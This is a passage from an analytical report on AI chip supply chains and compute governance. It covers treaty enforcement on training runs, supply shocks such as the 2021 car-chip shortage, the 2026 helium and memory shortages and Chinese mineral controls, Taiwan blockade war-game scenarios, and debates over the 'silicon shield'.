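Under a treaty, progress would probably be slower than the highest estimates suggest, because there would be no new, stronger models to copy from and researchers would have less compute for experiments. Even so, a threefold improvement each year would undermine the limit in this example within two years. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months.

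Enforcing those restrictions would be difficult. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which is more feasible because fairly few people can advance the frontier. But these researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and the interviews would matter much less if AI systems were doing the research.

### What if a state refuses inspection?

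Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse limits. Because chip production is concentrated, the United States and its allies could take the milder step of no longer supplying those states with chips. A country that makes no advanced chips would then fall further behind each year.

This would not work on China, which makes its own chips, and nobody could use it against the United States. A treaty would therefore need both governments to agree and to let each other confirm that their military sites contain no hidden clusters. Neither has an obvious reason to allow that unless it fears advanced AI more than it fears giving away military secrets.

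The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limits on who can develop powerful AI are nearly unenforceable, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They also think such limits leave AI in the hands of a few organisations, so that one failure or abuse does more damage. They would rather strengthen defences, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

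The objection about power is at least as serious as the practical one. A body that decides which training runs may go ahead would have great influence over companies, armies and scientific research, as well as a register of nearly every large cluster in the world. Barnett points out that governments could use much the same system to steer or slow AI as to halt it, which he counts as an advantage. But that flexibility would also let a government build the system for safety and later use it to protect its own lead.

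Giving several governments a vote on each training run would spread the power among them, but Ansari finds no prototype of such a system and rates it as speculative. The voting rule would also be hard to choose, because requiring unanimity would let any one member block everyone else's work, while requiring only a majority would let a group of allies shut down a rival.

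## What have past supply disruptions shown?

Since 2020, the chip industry and its customers have been through a pandemic shortage, two large earthquakes in Taiwan, two wars that cut off essential gases and several trade disputes. As far as is publicly known, none stopped a leading-edge fab for more than a few days. Makers of cars, phones and computers lost far more, usually because they held little stock or because other buyers could pay more for the same parts.

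### Stocks, substitutes and cost

A cut in supply does the most damage when buyers have no substitute, hold little stock and must wait years for new capacity. Stocks often last longer than their size suggests, because most disruptions remove only part of the supply. Suppose a fab holds enough of a gas to run for 30 days without deliveries. If deliveries fall by 30 per cent, it draws on its stock only for the missing 30 per cent, so it can run normally for 100 days (30 ÷ 0.3).

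Akimitsu's point about gallium, that a higher price barely changes the cost of a chip while a complete loss could stop production, applies to any cheap but essential input. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, a tenfold price rise adds 9 per cent to that cost. The effect is much larger for an expensive input:

| Input's share of cost | Price doubles | Price rises tenfold | Input unavailable |
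|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cost up 1% | Cost up 9% | No output |
| 15% | Cost up 15% | Cost up 135% | No output |

A chipmaker can therefore pay almost any price for a scarce gas or metal, as long as some is still for sale. The shortage then falls on buyers who can't pay as much.

### The car-chip shortage of 2021

When the pandemic closed car factories in spring 2020, carmakers cancelled their chip orders. Foundries sold the capacity to electronics companies, and when car sales recovered sooner than expected, the carmakers had to wait. Huawei had also added to demand by stockpiling chips before US restrictions cut it off that September. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas stopped Samsung's fab in Austin for several weeks. The following month, a fire damaged a Japanese fab owned by Renesas, a major maker of car chips, and the company needed about three months to restore full output.

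The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would cut carmakers' 2021 output by 7.7 million vehicles and their sales by $210 billion. Some car chips were still scarce in 2023. Most of the scarce chips were made on older process nodes, where low profits had discouraged companies from building new fabs. Buyers also had few chips in reserve. The US Commerce Department found that the median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

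Governments responded to the shortage mainly with subsidies, including the CHIPS Act of August 2022. The United States introduced its broad controls on China two months later, so the shortage did not make it noticeably more cautious about restrictions.

### Earthquakes in Taiwan, and neon from Ukraine

Taiwan's recent earthquakes caused much smaller losses because the fabs survived. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake near Hualien on 3 April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its machines running again within ten hours. It later put its loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million). The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but closer to TSMC's fabs in Tainan, and it ruined more wafers. TSMC estimated that loss at NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), or about 0.6 per cent of its revenue for the quarter.

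After both earthquakes, production recovered within days, before governments had any reason to change their rules. But the buildings and most of the machines remained intact, so these earthquakes are a poor guide to the effects of a stronger one directly beneath a group of fabs.

The war in Ukraine threatened the supply of neon, the main gas in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. Two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped production soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. Prices rose severalfold, but no major chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon. Chipmakers had found other suppliers and built up stocks after an earlier price spike, which followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. They could also recycle the gas and adjust the lasers to use less.

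Russia further tightened supply in mid-2022 by requiring government permission to export neon and similar gases. *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* (Jacobs) reports that the shortage led South Korea to develop local production and look for more suppliers.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, carry reactive gases and find leaks in vacuum chambers, and they have no good substitute for it. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. At the start of March 2026, Iranian strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar extracts helium from natural gas. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also stranded about 200 special helium containers. Helium prices rose by 40 to 100 per cent within weeks.

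Taiwan was especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. South Korea had bought about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar. By late March, the shortage was already affecting production at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chipmaking, and at other companies, according to a VAT manager cited in Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026).

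But chipmakers use only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's helium, according to *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026). Even without Qatar, the world could produce more than four times what they needed. Chipmakers could outbid most other users, and they switched suppliers quickly. By July, the United States had become the largest source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). TSMC raised its sales forecast in October, so it probably lost little output to the shortage.

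EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that two of Ras Laffan's gas-processing lines, which account for about 17 per cent of Qatar's liquefied natural gas capacity, will be out of use for three to five years. The rest could return to normal within weeks if the strait reopened.

Some governments made the shortage worse by limiting helium exports. Russia restricted them, and China imposed a temporary ban on 10 July. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) interprets the ban as a sign that the Chinese government did not expect supplies to recover soon. In October, the United States declared helium a critical material, according to Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026). Switching suppliers has also made Asian fabs more dependent on the United States, which already controls much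 of their equipment.

### China's controls on gallium and rare earths

China has used its control of minerals to put pressure on the United States, much as the United States has used chips. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply. The processor dies in AI accelerators are mostly silicon, but gallium compounds are important in radar, power chips and some of the lasers that send data between servers.

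In April 2025, China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and some chipmaking materials. This disrupted car factories within weeks. Ford, for example, closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets.

The measures that China announced on 9 October 2025 went much further and closely resembled American rules. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025) compares them to the American foreign direct product rule, because they covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology. A German company could have needed China's permission to sell a component to a fab in Arizona. Chinese officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory chips or AI with possible military uses.

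China also copied the American "Affiliates Rule", which BIS had issued ten days earlier. That rule extended the restrictions on an Entity List company to any business it owned at least half of. The Chinese version did the same for companies on China's own lists.

The two governments suspended these measures in November 2025, before most of the Chinese ones had taken effect. In November 2026, they extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China separately suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Its ban on exports to American military users and the April 2025 licences remain in place, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

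#### How quickly could other countries replace these minerals?

Gallium should be the easier of the two to replace, because companies can recover it without opening a mine, from the ores that refineries already turn into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc plants worldwide could supply five times current gallium production if they added the right equipment.

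The main obstacle to making gallium outside China is price. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped making it when cheaper Chinese supplies became available. A new plant would face the same risk if China lifted its restrictions, so it would probably need a subsidy or a guaranteed buyer.

Rare earth supplies would take longer to replace, because a new mine usually takes a decade or more from discovery to production, and China also does about 90 per cent of the world's processing. Manufacturers can use less in each product, but a magnet without rare earths is only about a tenth as strong as the best ones.

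### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. If a car used 500 of them at 3 cents each, they would cost $15. Carmakers could easily have paid ten times as much, but they couldn't finish cars without the chips.

The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia at the end of September 2025, saying it wanted to stop Wingtech from moving operations to China. The Chinese government responded by banning exports of Nexperia's chips. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from a packaging plant in Dongguan, so the ban affected carmakers within weeks.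 Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and estimated that it would lose about 110,000 vehicles to the shortage.

Both governments reversed their measures within two months, and the car-chip shortage eased. But Nexperia remains split. Its Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from the Dutch headquarters in October 2025 and have since used wafers from Chinese suppliers. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the Dutch company sued Wingtech in November 2026 and that Wingtech rejected the claim, which it said was for $2 billion. A Chinese court has frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

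China's leverage came from concentration in an unglamorous step, the packaging of simple chips. Many companies can do this work, but carmakers need time to test and approve a new supplier. A regulator that looked only at advanced chips would have missed the risk.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory shortage began with a surge in demand rather than a fire, war or export ban. The three big memory makers had cut investment during an earlier slump, and Samsung had slowed construction of a new factory. Existing factories resulted from investment decisions made three or four years earlier, according to an analyst in Mint's *The global memory-chip shortage will cost us all*.

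AI companies then bought far more memory than expected. HBM makes the shortage worse because it takes up so much factory capacity. Sharma (2026) reports in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* that producing one bit of HBM means giving up about three bits of ordinary memory. If factories that made only ordinary memory moved a tenth of their capacity to HBM, they would lose 10 per cent of their original output and gain HBM equal to only about 3 per cent of it.

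Revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the amount shipped rose by about 4 per cent, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per bit must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Some prices rose more, such as the contract price of a common 2-gigabyte chip, which went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

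These increases matter much more to a computer maker than a rise in helium prices does to a fab. If memory made up 15 per cent of a laptop's hardware cost and became 4.5 times as expensive, the hardware would cost about 50 per cent more.

#### Who went without?

Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 per cent. Some device makers raised prices, some used less memory, and some closed. The head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese seller of memory products, warned in November that some customers might soon be unable to get memory at any price, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*.

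Large AI companies have protected themselves with long contracts. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes deals of up to five years in which customers pay 25 to 30 per cent in advance or help fund new factories. SK Hynix has sold its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029. Small companies can rarely pay that far ahead, so their access to memory could remain poor even after production starts to grow.

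Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from 2028 to after 2030. Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028. TeamGroup's chief executive expects supply to meet demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, while SK Hynix's finance chief expects the shortage to last through 2030. Memory makers benefit if customers believe the later dates, because worried customers sign longer contracts. All these forecasts depend on AI companies continuing to buy, and the industry misjudged demand badly only a few years ago.

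Governments seem to have left the companies to decide who gets memory, although BIS did protect American buyers in its conditions for H200 sales to China.

### Did scarcity make the controls stronger?

Chip shortages have made companies more willing to obey export controls, because they can easily sell elsewhere the chips they withhold from Chinese customers. But shortages also raise prices on the unofficial market, which makes smuggling more profitable. They therefore improve compliance most among large suppliers, whose sales are easy to trace.

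Mineral shortages have weakened U.S. export controls by giving China something to withhold in return. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China's suspension of its October 2025 measures, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). This was a real concession because it left the subsidiary loophole open. The Trump administration had also linked its decision to allow H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. China had leverage because it could credibly threaten to stop production at American factories, whereas higher mineral prices alone could not have stopped it.

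Even so, the threat did not prevent every new American restriction. The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and five days later China announced that it would keep its gallium ban suspended for another two months. China may have wanted to protect the wider truce, or to save its response for the negotiations in January. Because the extension was so short, it is weak evidence that China will tolerate further controls.

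Both governments also weaken their position if they carry out their threats too often. South Korea looked for new sources of neon after one shortage, and Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries found new wafer suppliers within a year. Rare-earth mines and advanced lithography machines take much longer to replace, so threats to withhold rare earths or lithography machines should remain effective for longer.

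## What would happen if Taiwan's chip factories stopped?

Taiwan probably makes between 80 and 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips and does most of the packaging that turns them into AI accelerators. A long stoppage would cut off most new computing power for everyone outside China. How soon supply ran out and how long it took to recover would depend on whether the fabs had lost their fuel, foreign suppliers or machines.

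### Quarantine, blockade, invasion and earthquake

In a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would inspect ships bound for Taiwan and turn some of them back. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explains in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. China could therefore present a quarantine as ordinary policing of its own territory, perhaps by accusing Taiwan of breaking Chinese law on chip exports. In the milder scenario in the German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, US warships escort merchant ships through a quarantine for several weeks without incident. Chip production might hardly suffer in that case.

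| Event | What it cuts off | Likely state of the fabs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Some shipping, perhaps some chip exports | Running, if fuel still arrives |
| Blockade | Fuel, materials, spare parts and exports | Intact but idle |
| Invasion | All of these, plus staff, foreign engineers and data links | Damaged, possibly in Chinese hands |
| Major earthquake under the fabs | Buildings and machines, perhaps power and water | Damaged, but foreign suppliers can help with repairs |

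In a February 2026 report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), the research group Bloomberg Economics considers a war or a full blockade unlikely for now and expects tensions to rise without a major crisis. American intelligence agencies have also concluded that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

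### How long would the power last?

Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran of a blockade set in 2028. Each week, players decided how to attack or defend convoys, and a model calculated how much cargo arrived and how much electricity Taiwan could generate. Most games fixed in advance how far each side would escalate, but in five the players could choose.

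In every scenario of the CSIS war game on a Chinese blockade, Taiwan's natural gas ran out after about 10 days. Without new deliveries, coal lasted 7 weeks and oil 20. If nothing got through, electricity production fell to 20 per cent of normal by the ninth week, which CSIS considers enough only for emergency services. All manufacturing would stop at that level, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

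TSMC alone uses very roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. Keeping its fabs at full output would therefore take about half of the power left in the ninth week, leaving less for hospitals and water pumps. Even if the government made that choice, brief power cuts on an unstable grid could ruin the wafers inside the machines.

Convoys changed the results considerably. When Taiwan fought without American forces, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40 per cent of the ships heading there. In one game with American escorts, electricity fell to 35 per cent of normal but recovered fully within the 20 weeks, though more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. In a much worse game, China also attacked the power grid and American air bases, and Taiwan could meet only 24 per cent of its electricity demand.

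The games assume that Taiwan resists and nobody uses nuclear weapons. Two of the five games in which players chose their own moves still ended in general war, so a blockade could escalate beyond a fuel shortage. The games are only an indirect guide to chip output because they tracked imports, electricity and living conditions rather than production at particular fabs.

### What the economic estimates assume

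Bloomberg Economics modelled the first-year loss of economic output (GDP) in a blockade and in a war between the United States and China:

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |

In the war scenario, the world loses about $10.6 trillion. The war and blockade scenarios both last a year, although Bloomberg thinks a few months is plausible for a war and expects a blockade to end much sooner. The blockade scenario includes 50 per cent tariffs between the United States and China. In the war scenario, trade between the two countries stops and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia.

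Bloomberg assumes that losing Taiwan removes 62 per cent of cutting-edge logic chip capacity. That is lower than the 80 to 90 per cent estimated for the 3- and 5-nanometre nodes, probably because Bloomberg's figure covers a wider range of processes. Bloomberg then reduces the output of chip-using industries in line with the fall in supply. In its blockade scenario, production of phones and other advanced electronics falls by 60 per cent, and that of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent.

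That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Manufacturers short of chips would put them in their most valuable products, as carmakers did in 2021, so revenue might fall less than the number of units. But a factory that needs one particular Taiwanese chip may have to stop completely. Bloomberg's estimate of the world's loss in a war would exceed 15 per cent if every industry that depends on chips stopped.

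Other estimates are hard to compare with Bloomberg's. A confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that losing Taiwan's chip supply would cut output by 11 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026). Because the study is confidential, outsiders cannot check why its figures are so much higher than Bloomberg's. The research firm Rhodium Group found that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk of disruption, including up to $1.6 trillion of annual revenue in industries that need chips, according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. Revenue at risk is a different measure from lost GDP, because a company's revenue includes what it pays its suppliers.

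None of these figures is for an earthquake. An earthquake might cost less in the first year than a blockade that stopped the same fabs, because it wouldn't cause a trade war, but recovery could take much longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, says a new fab takes two to three years to build. The makers of chipmaking tools also already have waiting lists.

### What production would remain?

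| Place | What it could still supply | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | TSMC's 4-nanometre wafers and Intel's 18A | Packaging that TSMC does in Taiwan |
| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM, Samsung's logic chips, some packaging | Safe shipping, in a war |
| Japan | Materials, chipmaking tools and some memory | Advanced logic in volume |
| China | SMIC's 7-nanometre chips | Foreign HBM and, in a war, foreign spare parts |

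Arizona could have supplied about two-fifths of the dies that the four largest designers of AI accelerators needed in 2025, if Apple and every other customer had given up their wafers. This assumes that Arizona makes 5 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers, the upper end of the January 2026 estimate, which is about 14,000 a month. The four designers used about 34,000 a month in 2025, going by Epoch AI's estimates.

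The newest accelerators would still be unavailable, because they need 3-nanometre wafers. Their designers would have to rework them extensively before Samsung or Intel could make them, since each chip is designed for one company's process. Returning to an older 4-nanometre product would be quicker.

Packaging is the worse problem. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the capacity, and ASE, which is also Taiwanese, has some of the rest. The remaining capacity, less than 10 per cent, is mostly with Amkor, Samsung and Intel, which would need time to adapt their lines to unfamiliar products. Memory would probably not be the limit at first, because nearly all HBM comes from outside Taiwan. But SK Hynix buys the logic dies at the bottom of its newest stacks from TSMC, so the Korean supply also depends partly on Taiwan.

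The servers that hold the chips also depend on Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system uses 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Many of these companies have factories elsewhere, so their output is probably easier to replace than chip packaging.

A reasonable guess is that accelerator production outside China would fall to about a tenth of normal in the first year. The figure could be half or twice that, depending mainly on how quickly the remaining packaging companies expanded.

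### When would deliveries fall?

With Epoch AI's lags of about 16 weeks for logic dies and 8 for packaging, and ignoring stockpiles, each kind of stoppage has a different delay:

| Stoppage | When shipments of accelerators fall |
|---|---|
| Earthquake destroys the fabs but spares the packaging plants | After nearly 4 months |
| Earthquake destroys both | After nearly 2 months |
| Blockade stops fuel, but chips can still leave by air | After 2 to 4 months |
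| Full blockade or invasion, with no exports | Within days |

The range for the fuel blockade depends on whether the fabs and packaging plants close when the gas runs out or keep running until the coal runs out. In a full blockade, the production lags would offer no protection, because finished accelerators would be stuck on the island. Data centres abroad would receive only chips that had already left.

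The same lags would slow the recovery. If a full blockade idled the fabs for three months and restarting them took another three, the first accelerators from new wafers would ship about four months after that. Customers would therefore wait about ten months for anything except chips already on the island when the blockade began.

### A stock-and-flow example

How a stoppage would change who has computing power depends on both the chips each side already owns (the stock) and the chips it adds (the flow). In this invented example, bloc A holds 100 units of compute and adds 100 a year, while bloc B holds 15 and adds 5 a year from its own fabs.

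| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 |
| After two normal years | 300 | 25 | 12 to 1 |
| After two years if A adds only 10 a year | 120 | 25 | 4.8 to 1 |

After the stoppage, A's relative lead over bloc B shrinks instead of growing, even though B builds nothing extra. If the stoppage continued indefinitely, the ratio of A's total to B's would approach that of their yearly additions, 10 to 5, or 2 to 1. This would take a long time, since after ten years A would still have 200 units to B's 65, about three times as many.

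Real computing power has been growing much faster than bloc A's. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that it has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1. After a complete one-year halt, the world would have 30 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had (1 ÷ 3.3), and after two years, 9 per cent.

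A rough calculation for the actual blocs can start from the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that *Largest AI Data Center* gives as the world total on 31 March 2026. About 1.8 million of these were in China, going by ChinaTalk's estimates without the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The calculation assumes that a crisis ends the rentals. It then adds Epoch's 2026 production estimates, 23 million for Nvidia and 0.9 million for Huawei, and leaves out all other designers:

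| | Outside China | In China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18.4 million | 1.8 million | 10 to 1 |
| After a normal year | 41.4 million | 2.7 million | 15 to 1 |
| After a year at a tenth of Nvidia's normal output | 20.7 million | 2.7 million | 8 to 1 |

Even the ratio of 8 to 1 may overstate China's gain, because Huawei's output includes chips with foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would add about 0.5 million H100-equivalents and the ratio would be 9 to 1. A stoppage would prevent the rest of the world from pulling further ahead, but China would need many years to catch up this way.

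#### How fast would the stock wear out?

Most AI chips are new because the stock is growing rapidly. If it grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 per cent of the chips are less than a year old. If every chip worked for exactly five years, less than 1 per cent of the stock (1 ÷ 3.3⁴) would fail in the first year of a halt, because only those chips were already more than four years old when production stopped. The total loss would reach about 9 per cent after three years and 30 per cent after four, and the remaining chips would all fail in the fifth year.

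Real chips do not all fail at the same age. If 5 per cent broke down at random each year, about 10 per cent would be gone after two years. Owners would also strip broken servers for parts and keep old chips they would normally have replaced. Ageing would therefore matter little in a short crisis but a great deal after about four years, by which time factories in Arizona and elsewhere might be producing much more.

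### Existing chips become the scarce asset

If few new chips were being sold, regulators would have to deal mainly with the companies that own existing ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The US government could therefore regulate most AI compute through five American companies, although some of their data centres are abroad.

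Denying export licences would have much less effect, because nobody could make the chips anyway. The November 2026 rule on remote access would also weaken. An operator in Malaysia with no prospect of new chips would have less to lose by renting its old ones to a Chinese company, which would probably offer far more money for them. Used chips would also become more valuable to smugglers. Location checks and registers of existing chips, which help little when most of the stock is less than a year old, would become much more useful.

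The US government would also gain more control over the remaining production. The supply of accelerators would depend on the few packaging lines outside Taiwan. Amkor and Intel, which package chips, are American companies, so the government would have more direct authority over them than it has over TSMC.

The harder decisions would be about how to allocate computing capacity domestically. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading AI developers use only part of the world's stock, so one of them could keep growing by taking capacity from other users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly four times as many as a year earlier. If that number quadrupled again, OpenAI would need 6.8 million, a third of the world's stock, and after another year at that rate it would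 need 27 million, which is more than the world has.

Larger training runs would therefore still be possible at first, but someone would have to choose between training new models, running existing ones for customers, and military or scientific work. If governments did nothing, the cloud companies would choose, and they would probably favour their own products and customers with long contracts. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its orders ahead of others, but it is less clear how far it lets officials reassign computing capacity that a customer is already renting.

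### Do the fabs deter an attack?

Many people in Taiwan believe that the island's chip industry is a "silicon shield" that protects it, because a war would deprive China of chips it needs. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think this idea misidentifies the deterrent. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a reason to seize the fabs and run them. But China could not run them profitably, because they depend on ASML's machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, all of which would stop arriving after a seizure.

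This is a convincing argument against invading to capture the fabs. PC Gamer's *An invasion of Taiwan would shut down global chip production* quotes a similar warning that "nobody can control TSMC by force". The United States would also not need to bomb the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands. Withdrawing parts and engineers would have much the same effect, though more slowly, because the machines would run for a while without support. Some Americans have urged the United States to consider bombing them, according to The Wire China's *The Taiwan Debate Is Heading in a Dangerous Direction*.

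There are several reasons to doubt that losing Taiwan's chips would deter China from invading. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the Chinese government wanted unification long before the AI boom and does not base that aim on economic benefit. Chinese regulators are also considering a ban on domestic companies using foreign foundries such as TSMC. If China is preparing to manage without Taiwan's chips, it has less to fear from losing them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also shows that a government may accept heavy economic losses to take territory.

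China would still suffer from a war even if it needed no Taiwanese chips, because it would lose trade with its largest customers. That loss may deter its leaders more than anything specific to TSMC. The fact that China has not attacked doesn't show which cause mattered more. Swift told the CSIS audience that people often credit their own strategy with deterring an attack without investigating why it did not happen.

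Reliance on Taiwan's chips gives the United States a reason to defend the island, but it could also draw the United States into a war it would otherwise avoid. Goldstein (2026) names this danger in the title *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

### Does denying chips make an attack more tempting?

In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a February 2025 article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson argues that export controls have reduced the protection that TSMC gives Taiwan. He observes that the controls push China to manage without TSMC, while the American AI industry depends on it completely. A war that destroyed the factories would then hurt the United States more than before and China less.

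Thompson took the argument further in Stratechery in January 2026. If AI were about to give the United States an unassailable military advantage and China had no access to the technology, he argued, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC with missiles, even without invading. He would therefore let Nvidia sell chips to China and let Huawei order from TSMC again, but would ban sales of chipmaking tools to China so that it remained dependent on Taiwan.

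The growth of installed compute gives some support to the worry about timing. Destroying the fabs would leave existing chips running, and at recent growth rates the number held by the United States and its allies roughly triples each year. A Chinese leader who expected compute to decide the military balance would therefore have a reason to attack early. But an attack would still leave China far behind for years and expose it to a war and a severe recession. It would make sense only to a leader who thought that further growth in American compute would be disastrous but that the chips already installed were not.

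Thompson's remedy also needs China's cooperation. China has kept out Nvidia's H200 even though the United States offered it, and a ban on using foreign foundries would rule out TSMC. Selling more chips might slow China's move away from Taiwan, but it cannot restore a dependence the Chinese government is trying to end. If the Council on Foreign Relations is right that China's aims in Taiwan have little to do with chips, neither selling nor withholding them would change the risk of war much.
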